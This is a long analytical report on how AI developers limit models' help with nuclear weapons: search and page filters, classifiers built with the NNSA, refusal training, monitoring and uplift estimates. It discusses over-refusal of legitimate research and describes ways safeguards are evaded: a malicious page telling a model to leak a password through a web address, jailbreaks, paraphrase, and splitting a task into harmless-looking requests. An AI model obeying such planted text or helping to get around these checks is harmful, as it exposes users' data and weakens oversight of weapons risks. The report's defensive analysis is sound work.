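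Other restrictions prevent data theft. A malicious web page could instruct a model to add a user's password to a web address and open it, which would send the password to whoever runs that site. OpenAI therefore doesn't let its deep research tool construct arbitrary addresses, and Anthropic limits Claude to addresses that the user or earlier results have supplied. These limits also stop a model from opening a file by guessing its address when the publisher has unlinked the file but not deleted it. The model could still open the file if a search engine returned its address, as search engines did for many of the Pentagon's testing reports.

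Some blocklists target harmful content. OpenAI lists a blocklist among its measures against disallowed content in deep research, and another for privacy, but doesn't say whether they contain sites, names or other words.

### Checking the page before the model reads it

The developer can check a page's text instead of its address. After the tool fetches a page, a classifier labels it, and the software passes it on, removes some passages or withholds it. This is a stronger safeguard because copies of a text should get the same label wherever they are.

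Anthropic found Claude 3.5 Sonnet too expensive to use as a filter over a whole training corpus, but a model opens few enough pages per question that a developer could afford to check them with a capable classifier. If the classifier misses a document, the developer can correct the error that day without retraining the model.

Scans with garbled text and documents in other languages are still likely to cause errors. Someone also has to decide which nuclear texts are dangerous. OpenAI used no classified information when it tested deep research on nuclear subjects, and it acknowledged that this limited its assessment of some steps in weapons development. A company writing rules for a page check without classified information would have the same difficulty.

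It is unclear how thoroughly developers now check the pages their models fetch. OpenAI says it scans ChatGPT agent's "external tool calls", which could mean only the agent's requests or also the pages that come back. The research organisation FAR.AI tested the agent for 40 hours and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some but not all of the safeguards. OpenAI reports that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring while the agent reasoned and used tools, which made that monitoring a potential single point of failure.

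Address blocks and page checks do not apply to text that a user supplies. Anyone can download a public report and upload it to the conversation without using the search tool. To catch such text, the developer would have to check everything that enters the context, which is closer to what Anthropic's nuclear classifier does.

### Passing on less of a page

Some search tools let a company limit how much text reaches the model. Anthropic's example setting is 100,000 tokens per page, or roughly 75,000 words. Companies can also cap the number of fetches, but Anthropic sets no default limit. Google allows 20 addresses per request and up to 34 megabytes from each. OpenAI has a setting called a "return token budget", presumably for a similar purpose.

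These limits depend on length rather than content, and most technical reports would fit within them. A much tighter limit wouldn't be a good safeguard either, because it might let through a sensitive table at the beginning of a report and cut off the harmless history at the end.

A better design would have a separate model extract only what the question requires. If a user asked how many physicists took part in the Nth Country Experiment, the extracting model could return the number and a couple of dates, and the answering model would never receive the technical pages. This works well for historical questions, but when the question is technical, the relevant passage may be the one the developer wants to withhold.

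### Recording searches for review

A record of searches can reveal a pattern that no single query shows. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, to look for people trying to misuse ChatGPT agent. It can ban them, and in extreme cases may notify the police. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI may monitor a suspicious account more closely, block a wider range of answers or suspend the account. OpenAI describes these reviews as covering biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks.

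OpenAI expects that somebody would have to question a model over weeks or months to cause serious biological harm, which gives reviewers some time to notice. A nuclear weapons project would probably take longer. But by the time reviewers notice a pattern, the user has read the earlier answers, and a determined person can spread the questions over several accounts.

In some cases there may be no record to review. Anthropic offers the basic versions of its search and fetch tools under an arrangement called zero data retention. Companies have good reasons to want this, such as protecting their clients' secrets, but the arrangement makes a later investigation much harder. If a record does exist and marks the nuclear pages that the classifier flagged, it is a reading list much like the one that officials withheld from the Nth Country report, and the developer has to protect it.

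### When harmless pages add up

A collection of pages can be sensitive even if every page in it is harmless. OpenAI describes this aggregation problem for personal information. Someone's address, hobbies and family ties may each reveal little, but together they can give a full picture of their life.

American classification rules address the same problem. Under Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that meets the standards for classification and isn't revealed by the individual items. The order doesn't govern Restricted Data, but Department of Energy reviewers seem to have reasoned similarly when they withheld the Nth Country bibliography.

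The rule requires officials to judge the collection, whereas a page-by-page check judges only its parts. Suppose a classifier gives each text a danger score s, and the software blocks anything that scores t or more. Pages d₁ to dₙ all pass if

s(dᵢ) < t for every page i

A check on the whole collection would instead require

s(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) < t

where the plus signs mean putting the texts together. The first condition can hold when the second doesn't, so the model may end up with a sensitive collection after every page has passed.

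Models are getting better at assembling such collections. SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent ten very hard biology questions that each required finding a single obscure publication or a particular set of publications. OpenAI reported that the agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Ten questions is a small sample, and they were a harmless stand-in for dangerous ones, but finding publications like these is the kind of work that took the Nth Country physicists so long.

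In discussing the security of nuclear sites, the Frontier Model Forum suggests limiting the information that models can collate and process. Developers could remove some information from models or use classifiers that flag keywords, and the nuclear industry could restrict what is public. The Forum adds that openness about civilian nuclear facilities may have been less risky when people had to request information and combine it by hand.

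Another way to impose such a limit is to check the whole context every time a new page arrives. For 40 pages, that means checking 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 pages of text instead of 40. Checking after every tenth page would reduce this to 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100, which seems manageable. Recognising a sensitive combination is harder, because a developer, unlike the officials who classify a compilation, usually doesn't know the secret it might reveal.

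A user can also collect the pieces in separate conversations and combine them elsewhere. OpenAI says it has automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations for its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, but such systems need a way to connect the conversations. A separate OpenAI monitor, which looks for misbehaviour by the model itself, can't link certain requests from outside software because they carry no lasting identifier. OpenAI lets companies label requests with an identifier for each end user, which would help connect a user's conversations if companies use it.

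### A restricted document store

O'Brien and colleagues propose giving vetted users more access than others. The developer would connect a filtered model to a separate database of sensitive documents, and the software would search that database only for vetted users.

This arrangement depends on the filter, because an unfiltered model might give anyone the same facts from its weights. For nuclear literature, it also depends on the restrictions on ordinary web search, because an untrusted user's model may otherwise find the store's documents on the open web. A store would work much better for unpublished material than for public documents, where it would mostly be a convenient way to exempt trusted researchers from the page checks.

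OpenAI's programmes vary access in a similar way, though they relax restrictions on the model's answers and don't provide a document store. Its biology research programme accepts organisations after checking the institution and its intended use, and it still blocks the most dangerous help. In cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration attack under its normal safeguards, and 92% with the access that OpenAI gives to approved defenders. OpenAI describes no equivalent programme for nuclear researchers.

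Vetting would be easier for some nuclear researchers than for others. A reactor engineer usually has an employer that can vouch for them, but historians and arms control analysts may work alone or for small organisations that criticise the government. Los Alamos turned away Alex Wellerstein when he was a graduate student, and a strict access programme might have turned him away too.

### What researchers would lose

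Stricter checks generally stop more legitimate work. When SecureBio tested safeguards on biology requests, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

That may sound tolerable, but research involves many pages. If a page check wrongly blocked 4.7% of harmless pages, independently of one another, the chance of losing at least one page out of 40 would be

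1 − 0.953⁴⁰ ≈ 0.85

With an error rate of 1%, the chance would be about 33%. In practice the errors would cluster in subjects that share much of their vocabulary with weapons research. A reactor engineer reading about fuel costs might never notice the check, but one studying criticality accidents could have many pages blocked, as could an arms control analyst comparing estimates of how plutonium ages.

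Missing pages are worse if the researcher doesn't know about them. A historian might receive a confident summary of a weapons programme that leaves out the most important report on it. The model could name the page it couldn't read, but that would point other users to documents the developer considers dangerous. Google's "unsafe" status has this disadvantage. A developer could instead tell the historian that some sources were unavailable, without saying which or why, so that they at least know to look elsewhere.

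A block on the search tool is still a smaller loss than a government withdrawing a document, because the historian can read the report in a browser. The block mainly slows the historian down. That delay is reasonable for a narrow check, but harder to justify when the check covers most of reactor physics.

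## Blocking questions and answers about nuclear weapons

A developer can also check a model's answers with an output classifier, a separate program that reads each answer and labels it acceptable or concerning. This works the same way whether the model learned a fact in training, found it through a search or read it in a file the user uploaded, because the model has to put the fact into an answer before the user can see it. The classifier can therefore catch information from a document that the training filter missed, or from a page that got past screening of the search results.

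The developer can enforce the check only on its own servers because the classifier is separate from the model. Ordinary software sends the text to the classifier and acts on the label, and users of a hosted model can't alter that software. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the classifier out, even if the developer published one alongside the weights.

Developers often check the question as well. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes classifiers that monitor both questions and answers in real time and can stop an answer. Other classifiers review conversations afterwards, and these can be more accurate because no user is waiting and they can use more computing power. Some of Anthropic's newer classifiers pass the question to a less capable model instead of blocking it. When Anthropic announced the nuclear classifier it had built with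 the NNSA, in August 2025, the classifier only flagged conversations for review.

### Building a classifier with the NNSA

The NNSA began assessing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in April 2024. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios that the agency's expertise made it "uniquely situated" for this work (*Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024). Its staff spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment, which means they deliberately tried to get dangerous help from it.

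The agency then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a nuclear weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to use it.

This partly got around the rule that keeps weapons scientists from telling most developers which public documents matter. A list of warning signs in a conversation doesn't have to identify any document, which may be why the agency could share it. The list still isn't public.

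Testing the classifier was awkward because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic used the agency's example prompts to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the synthetic prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

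Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic was already running the classifier on a limited amount of Claude's traffic by the time of the announcement. Anthropic called it an experimental addition to its safeguards.

### What the test figures imply

In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic did not publish how many prompts of each kind it used, but the three figures are enough to work out the proportions. If p is the share of prompts that were concerning, all the errors came from that share, so

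0.052 × p = 0.038

and p is about 0.73. Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning.

Of 300 prompts, about 219 would have been concerning and 81 harmless. The classifier would have missed about 11 of the 219. That is a fairly solid detection rate, with a margin of error of roughly three percentage points.

The perfect score on harmless prompts is much less informative, because 81 is a small number. A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. If the true rate is f, the chance that n harmless prompts all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for f gives approximately

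f = 3 ÷ n

The classifier flagged none of the 81 harmless prompts, so what statisticians call the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate of false flags at about 3.7%. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one false flag. The test therefore can't rule out a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 30.

The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resembled real conversations and that Anthropic had not already adjusted the classifier to suit them. Both assumptions are doubtful. The company refined the classifier over several rounds of testing, and it doesn't say whether the published figures come from prompts it hadn't used in those rounds. Anthropic's experiment with training filters had shown that a classifier can do very well on synthetic text but less well than hoped on real documents.

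### Why rare misuse makes small errors costly

Almost nobody who asks a chatbot about nuclear weapons is trying to build a weapon. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of a million conversations about nuclear subjects are concerning. A classifier that detects 94.8% of concerning conversations will catch about 95 of them. The number of harmless conversations it flags depends on its false positive rate.

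| False positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are concerning |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |

Even with a false positive rate of 1%, more than 99% of the flags would be mistakes. If the classifier blocked answers, it would interrupt about 10,000 harmless conversations to stop 95 concerning ones. Critics who consider the nuclear threat unproven would expect fewer than 100 concerning conversations in a million, which would lower every share in the table.

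A low enough rate would be hard to demonstrate. Under the rule of three, Anthropic would need 30,000 harmless prompts without a single error to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on the invented traffic.

These error rates are less of a problem for monitoring than for blocking. A false flag takes some review time and reduces the user's privacy, but the user still gets an answer. Monitoring also becomes more reliable as a person asks more questions, and Anthropic expects that somebody without expertise would need dozens of exchanges over weeks or months to make real progress on a weapon. If a person asked 40 concerning questions and the classifier caught each with a probability of 94.8%, it would miss about two. Those two answers might matter if the aim is to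 block every one, but a monitor would almost certainly have flagged the person many times.

This holds even if the monitor sees only some conversations. Suppose it checks a random tenth of them, and the person asks the 40 questions in separate conversations. Each then has about a 9.5% chance of being flagged, and the chance of at least one flag is

1 − 0.905⁴⁰ ≈ 0.98

The weak point is the assumption that the errors are independent. Somebody who finds one wording that the classifier misses can keep using it.

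### False flags during news from the Middle East

In real traffic, the classifier soon raised false flags that had not appeared in the test. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic corrected the labels with a second step called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. One conversation about a country's enrichment programme may look suspicious by itself, but a batch of similar ones in the same week suggests that people are discussing the news.

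If a second step cleared 99% of the false flags in the table, again an invented number, they would fall from 10,000 to 100. But a joint review takes place after the conversations, so it can't stop a real-time check from wrongly blocking an answer. It also has to avoid clearing a real attempt that appears among news questions.

The classifier also caught concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because the red teamers weren't writing prompts with this classifier in mind. But they were asking for dangerous things on purpose, and a person with something to hide would presumably be more careful. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic but gives no detection or false positive rate for that traffic.

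### Refusal training

Most chatbots would refuse an explicit request for a bomb design even without a separate classifier, because of refusal training. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of harmful and harmless requests, adjusting its weights so that it tends to decline the harmful ones and answer the others. The model can use everything it understands about the conversation when it decides whether to refuse.

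A model's tendency to refuse is stored in its weights, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets it too. They can remove it by further fine-tuning, as OpenAI's researchers did with their private version of gpt-oss. Users of a hosted model can't alter the weights, but they can try a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get around the refusal. If the jailbreak works, a classifier may still block the answer, because it is a separate program that checks the model's output.

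Anthropic switched off its production classifiers when it tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, so the results show how the model behaves on its own. The model responded safely to 94.67% of single harmful requests without developer instructions, and to 99.53% with the instructions Anthropic uses on its own website. The tests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, but the report on the model has no section on nuclear weapons.

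In many of the failures, the model refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail, which an output check might catch. In longer conversations, it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also slightly more willing than an earlier model to play an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. This could be a problem for nuclear weapons, because many harmless requests about them really are academic or historical.

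Evidence on how much protection classifiers add comes mainly from chemistry. Anthropic ran a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an early version of its classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was about 50.

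On seven of the eight questions, the successful answers also contained fewer of the expected details than answers from an unprotected model, partly because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. Anthropic cautions that the classifiers it uses in practice are smaller and tuned to make fewer false positives, so they may be easier to get past.

Anthropic says it can often adjust a classifier within 1 to 10 days of learning about a weakness. The adjustment reaches every user of a hosted model at once.

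### How much harmless work gets blocked

Published refusal rates for harmless requests now look very low. In the same tests, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects without the website's instructions, and 0.34% with them. Fable 5 refused 0.01% and 0.59%, respectively.

But these figures leave out the classifiers, which can block far more than the model itself refuses. Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers that intentionally blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model, so a refusal rate of 0.01% would hardly have matched a biologist's experience of using it.

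Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains the choice. The company could not yet reliably separate harmless from dangerous biology, and waiting until it could would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. It therefore added a wide safety margin, blocking requests that were very likely harmless because they resembled dangerous ones. Over the following weeks, its staff rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained it. In August 2026 this cut the number of biology questions passed to the other model by about 85%. The classifier still caught professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

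There is a similar trade-off in cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive work than Fable 5 did, but more than Claude Opus 5 does, because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model. A small program called a probe examines the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block it.

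OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer requests unnecessarily. This is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's biology tests, in which GPT-6 Astra refused more harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. An average over many subjects can improve while one sensitive subject gets worse, so a nuclear engineer or an arms control analyst can't learn much from the overall figure.

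None of these figures is about nuclear questions. A nuclear classifier with a wide safety margin would probably affect reactor engineers and weapons historians the way the first biology classifier affected biologists. It would affect fewer people, so the developer might have less reason to spend weeks refining it.

### Changes to nuclear safeguards in 2026

Anthropic's main safety policy no longer sets a threshold for nuclear weapons. In May 2025, the company's stricter safeguards applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, produce or deploy any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has two thresholds for producing weapons, which cover only chemical and biological weapons, and two others for misaligned AI systems and automated research.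 Version 3.0, from February 2026, already had no nuclear threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's commitment to maintain classifiers and other protections once a model reaches the chemical and biological thresholds.

The Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that Anthropic published to comply with a California law, covers nuclear and radiological threats, so the company still has a public process for assessing them. The change also doesn't show that Anthropic has withdrawn the nuclear classifier. But the policy's promise to maintain strong classifiers now covers only chemistry and biology, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise describes Fable's safeguards as covering cybersecurity and biology.

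What other developers have done is less clear. Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. OpenAI's description of its monitor for GPT-6 Astra covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

### Paraphrase and divided requests

A classifier learns from examples, so it may recognise a question in the usual technical vocabulary and miss the same question in everyday words or another language. Checking the answer helps, because a useful answer has to include the technical details however the user phrased the question. It helps less if the model's answer is also in wording or a language unfamiliar to the classifier.

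Dividing a project into harmless-looking requests is harder to prevent. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known software flaws, and reported 11 possible failures of the safeguards. In ten of these, the testers had split the task into defensive or educational requests, each of which Anthropic's rules allowed. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall aim.

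Six of the ten attempts still produced no working attack. The other four succeeded only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects such a model could have produced comparable results without Fable, so the leak may have made little difference.

The same approach could work better for nuclear subjects because much of the relevant physics and engineering is ordinary coursework. The second model could be an open-weight one on a private computer, where no classifier would check the combined parts. Reviewing a user's conversations together might reveal the pattern, but a student taking a reactor physics course could produce a similar one.

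Some dangerous requests may also be too short to show any pattern. Anthropic says its protection is weaker when a small amount of guidance is enough to cause harm. A skilled group that needs only one measurement from an old report might ask just one question.

### Rules that experts can't publish

Anthropic could improve its biology classifier by asking outside experts to comment on the rules. The NNSA can't open its nuclear indicators to the same criticism, because a would-be weapon designer could learn from them what officials worry about. Academic physicists and historians therefore can't point out that a rule flags ordinary scholarship, and independent testers can't check whether an important subject is missing. The NNSA could share only part of its knowledge even with Anthropic.

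Blocking can also reveal some of the information it is meant to protect. If a model explains nine steps of a historical programme and stops at the tenth, the user learns which step officials consider sensitive. Blocking a wider range of answers hides the sensitive step but also blocks more legitimate work. Silent monitoring doesn't reveal the step's sensitivity, but the user still receives the answer. A historian whose answer is blocked may reasonably want to know which sentence caused it, and the developer may be unable to say.

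## How much help a model adds when anyone can read the same documents

Blocking an answer achieves little if the user could have found the same information in an afternoon. The tests of filters, search controls and classifiers mostly measure how well each one keeps information from a model or its user. Finding out whether this makes anyone less likely to build a weapon requires a different test, one that compares people who use a model with people who use only the web.

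### Uplift as a difference between probabilities

As a formula, marginal uplift is the difference between two chances of success:

uplift = P(success with the model and the web) − P(success with the web alone)

Suppose 20 out of 100 people can finish a hard technical task within three months using ordinary web searches, and 34 out of 100 similar people can finish it if they also have a model. The uplift is 14 percentage points.

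How much a model helps depends heavily on the deadline, and also on the user's expertise. If a project takes a team three years alone and one year with a model, a team with two years needs the model to finish on time, but a team with four years doesn't. A novice may gain a lot from an explanation that a physicist doesn't need, but is also less likely to notice when the explanation is wrong. A claim that a model "provides uplift" is therefore not very informative without the deadline and the user's expertise.

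### The filter's benefit with search off and on

A filter's benefit is the amount by which it lowers the chance of success. It needs two definitions, because the model's search tool may be off or on:

benefit with search off = P(unfiltered model, search off) − P(filtered model, search off)

benefit with search on = P(unfiltered model, search on) − P(filtered model, search on)

In the invented example below, the chance of success with the web alone is still 20%.

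| | Search tool off | Search tool on |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 32% | 36% |
| Filtered model | 23% | 34% |
| Filter's benefit | 9 points | 2 points |

The filter cuts the uplift by three-quarters when search is off, from 12 points to 3, but by only an eighth when search is on, from 16 points to 14.

"Off" refers to the model's own search tool. The user can still search the web and paste a report into the conversation, so even a filtered model without a search tool can help explain what the user finds. This is why its figure in the table is 23% rather than 20%. Closed-book tests don't measure this help, so they probably overstate how well a filter works against someone willing to search.

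The numbers in the right-hand column could be very different for work that no single page covers. If the filtered model couldn't tell which of several conflicting reports was reliable, its users might succeed only 26% of the time with search on, and the filter's benefit would be 10 percentage points. The open-book results in biology support the smaller benefit for simple questions. There is no good evidence either way for long projects.

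Filling in the table with real numbers would take a large trial. By the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm), each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the two chances of success. Comparing the web alone with the filtered model and search, 20% against 34%, takes about 150 people per group. Comparing the two models with search off takes about 380, and comparing them with search on takes about 8,900. A trial of realistic size could therefore show whether a search-enabled model helps people, but it would probably miss a filter's effect on that help if the effect was only two points. Researchers have run trials with a web-only group for biological weapons, but no nuclear one appears to be public.

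### The footnote in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues note in a footnote that their filtered models could still use hazardous information if a search tool supplied it. They argue that the models probably offer limited uplift over a web-only user in such cases, because a person could use the search tool directly.

When a well-filtered model's answer contains a dangerous fact, the fact usually comes from a page that the model's tool fetched, though the filter may have missed some facts and the model may work out others. The user could have fetched the same page, so the model has saved them only the trouble of finding and reading it. The uplift is small only if that would have been easy.

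It was easy in the open-book test, at least by design, because a single abstract contained the answer. Someone who already has the abstract would gain almost nothing from a model on such questions, so the footnote is right about them. But the test can't measure uplift, because it leaves out the work a model might do better than its user.

The same reasoning counts against filtering. If people can easily find and understand a document, a model trained on it also adds little, and filtering it out prevents little. Filtering should help most with documents that both people and search tools struggle to find, such as a report that its publisher deleted after somebody had copied it into a training set. It should help least with well-known reports that outsiders have reposted on public websites.

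### Work that a search engine doesn't do

Besides fetching documents, a model can translate and explain them, combine scattered sources and carry out calculations. Some of this adds less than it seems to, because people without a model also have good tools, such as the free translation software on the web.

A model may not be much better than a person at finding documents for any single question. In the *LiveBrowseComp* tests, models with search found obscure recent facts about as often as human testers did. The model's advantage is probably that it can keep searching all night, which few people will do.

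Explanation is harder to replace, because a reader can learn the background to a report from a textbook but can't ask it about the particular sentence where they got stuck. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, expect models to reduce the need for tacit knowledge by guiding less experienced staff through work that used to require specialists. This is plausible for anything an expert could put into words, but less so for skill with materials and equipment, which people usually have to practise.

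The evidence on how well models combine sources is mixed. The Frontier Model Forum reports that experts at its 2025 workshops thought AI could draw new conclusions from scattered public data, which would lower the expertise and resources an attacker needs. But the models tested in *CL-bench* failed most of their tasks even when given all the documents they needed, though newer models may do better.

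Calculation is the hardest part of a model's help to dismiss, because people can't get it by using the search tool themselves. During testing, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Someone who can't do advanced physics gains far more from such a model than from a list of search results.

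A filter aimed at nuclear weapons documents would leave most of this ability in place, because the ability comes from general mathematics and science. Allison and Herzog point out that a model can become good at weapons physics without any company wanting it to. Companies make models good at all of science because this brings in revenue, and some competence relevant to weapons comes with it.

Calculations need reliable measurements as inputs, and someone has to check the results against the real world. Even the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment relied on anonymous bomb designers for test results. A model might produce a detailed calculation that its user can't verify, which is a poor basis for a project that may allow only one attempt.

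The footnote's argument is therefore good for questions with published answers but weaker for projects, and it gets weaker as models improve. Better reasoning raises the chance of success with both the filtered and the unfiltered model, so the total uplift can grow while the filter's benefit stays the same.

### Fissile material

A correct weapon design is useless without fissile material. The Forum's January 2026 update calls access to high-quality nuclear material "the principal bottleneck" for a malicious actor, ahead of hazardous knowledge. It suggests that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may be more appropriate than focusing on what AI models can do. It adds that biology and cybersecurity lack the same physical barriers and mature security arrangements.

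The effect on uplift is easy to see in a simple model. Let m be the chance that somebody obtains enough material and d the chance that they then turn it into a working weapon. The chance of a weapon is m × d. If an AI model raises only d, then

uplift = m × (increase in d)

Suppose a model raises d from 20% to 34%. Suppose also, using invented figures, that m is 1 in 100,000 for a lone person, 1 in 1,000 for an organised group and 1 in 2 for a determined government. The uplift is then 1.4 in a million for the lone person, 1.4 in 10,000 for the group and 7 in 100 for the government. The same help with design produces such different uplifts because most people who got it could never use it.

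A model could also raise m, the group's chance of obtaining material, and small changes there can matter more. If it doubled m to 2 in 1,000 and left d at 20%, the uplift would be 2 in 10,000, which is more than the group gained from all the help with design.

The Forum's workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation were mainly about this second kind of help. The experts considered the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities the worst outcomes. They thought AI might help an attacker find weaknesses at a site, plan an attack or deceive the staff. The attacker would still have to get past several independent layers of physical and computer security, with the strictest protection for the most sensitive material.

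Removing weapons literature from training data would do almost nothing to prevent theft. A thief needs to know about guards, computer networks and transport schedules, and can use a persuasive email written by a model trained without physics papers. The Forum says it can be difficult to distinguish harmful nuclear knowledge from general threats to critical infrastructure. Filtering out weapons documents therefore lowers d but leaves m roughly unchanged.

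The workshops left out weapon design because the experts thought it hard to assess without classified information, so the Forum's statement about the bottleneck is not based on a comparison between design help and theft. The conclusion still seems fairly safe, because Allison and Herzog, who write about states, also attribute the low odds of secret proliferation since the Cold War to the difficulty of acquiring fissile material, along with the visibility of large nuclear facilities.

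### Lone actors, groups and states

Fissile material is almost impossible for a lone person to get. Even with a perfect design and a helpful model, they would have to steal it from a guarded facility or buy it from a seller who might be an undercover police officer. Restricting nuclear knowledge in models therefore barely reduces the danger from such a person, though it might prevent some alarming conversations.

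A group has a slightly better chance of obtaining material, perhaps through an insider. If it did, it would have few specialists and little time before the authorities came looking for it. A model that explained and calculated quickly would therefore be much more useful to it than to a government that could spend years studying the literature. The increase in d could well be largest for such a group. The overall uplift is still small because m is small, but an explosion in a city would be so destructive that even a small reduction in its probability is worth something.

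A state can make its own fissile material and employ its own physicists. Its main difficulty is finishing before anyone finds out. According to Allison and Herzog, outsiders watch for the production of fissile material because the later work can be done in small laboratories that are hard to observe. They also expect AI to help produce the material, in which case m wouldn't stay fixed for a state either. For a state, uplift means a better chance of building a weapon undetected, which a three-month technical task measures poorly.

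Allison and Herzog describe the race between hiding and detecting with what they call a Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P(t) is a state's ability to evade detection at time t, and D(t) is the rest of the world's ability to detect it. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, which means detection has the advantage. P then rises along a smooth S-shaped curve, driven by commercial technology, while D rises in steps. The steps reflect past improvements in detection, which mostly followed crises such as the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991.

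The index has arbitrary units, and Allison and Herzog present it as a way to organise the problem rather than a forecast. It can show what would happen if evasion improved faster than detection, but it isn't evidence that this is happening. The second term is the most useful here because AI also helps inspectors and intelligence agencies analyse satellite images and trade records, so a state's uplift from AI depends partly on how others use it.

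### Whether AI can replace scarce experts

If a shortage of experts holds a state back, the cost of the material matters less to the uplift calculation. Allison and Herzog write that language models may soon substitute for the skilled people a state has needed to design a bomb and conceal the work. They cite several sources for this, including *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a chapter by Jeffrey Kaplow, a political scientist at William & Mary, and Ryan Musto. Allison and Herzog think that, in the worst case, leading models could rival a whole weapon design team within a few years.

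There is less agreement on this point than the article's citations suggest. The article also cites a work by Pan and Cheng for it, but later presents the same work as an example of optimism about non-proliferation. It also discusses Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes. Complex equipment, the need for tacit knowledge and weak institutions have slowed such programmes before.

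Allison and Herzog reply that AI, unlike a new machine, is everywhere and people already know how to use it. They compare it with drone racing in Ukraine, where hobbyists became the core of the country's military drone operations. The comparison is only partly convincing, because drone racers had already practised most of what the army needed, while people who use a chatbot at work have not practised running a nuclear laboratory. Montgomery's argument looks stronger for manufacturing and managing a large programme, but Allison and Herzog's looks stronger for analysis and design, which a small team can do on computers.

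If they are right about design, an AI model could also make a secret programme smaller. A government that needs 20 specialists instead of 200 (these numbers are also invented) has fewer people who might defect or attract attention by disappearing from universities. A model could help in this way even if the state already had all the necessary knowledge. Filtering declassified reports out of the training data would hardly affect such a state, because it would gain almost nothing from a model's memory of them.

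### Heidy Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, doubts the premise of nuclear safeguards for AI. In October 2025, WIRED reported on her dispute with Anthropic. She makes the broader argument in her academic work.

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the policy debate has focused on hypothetical CBRN threats and neglected how armed forces already use AI for surveillance and targeting. They want developers to keep personal data away from commercial models, because it can help a military system find people. On this view, developers should worry more about the photographs and addresses of millions of people in their training data than about bomb physics.

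In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) criticise how AI companies assess danger. They object that "red-teaming" has come to mean looking for harmful outputs, whereas in computer security it means testing how well an organisation detects and responds to a staged attack. They argue that general tests of a model can't show whether a particular use is safe. They also think companies with a stake in the result have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to the public. Corporate secrecy and military classification together, they say, make independent scrutiny even harder.

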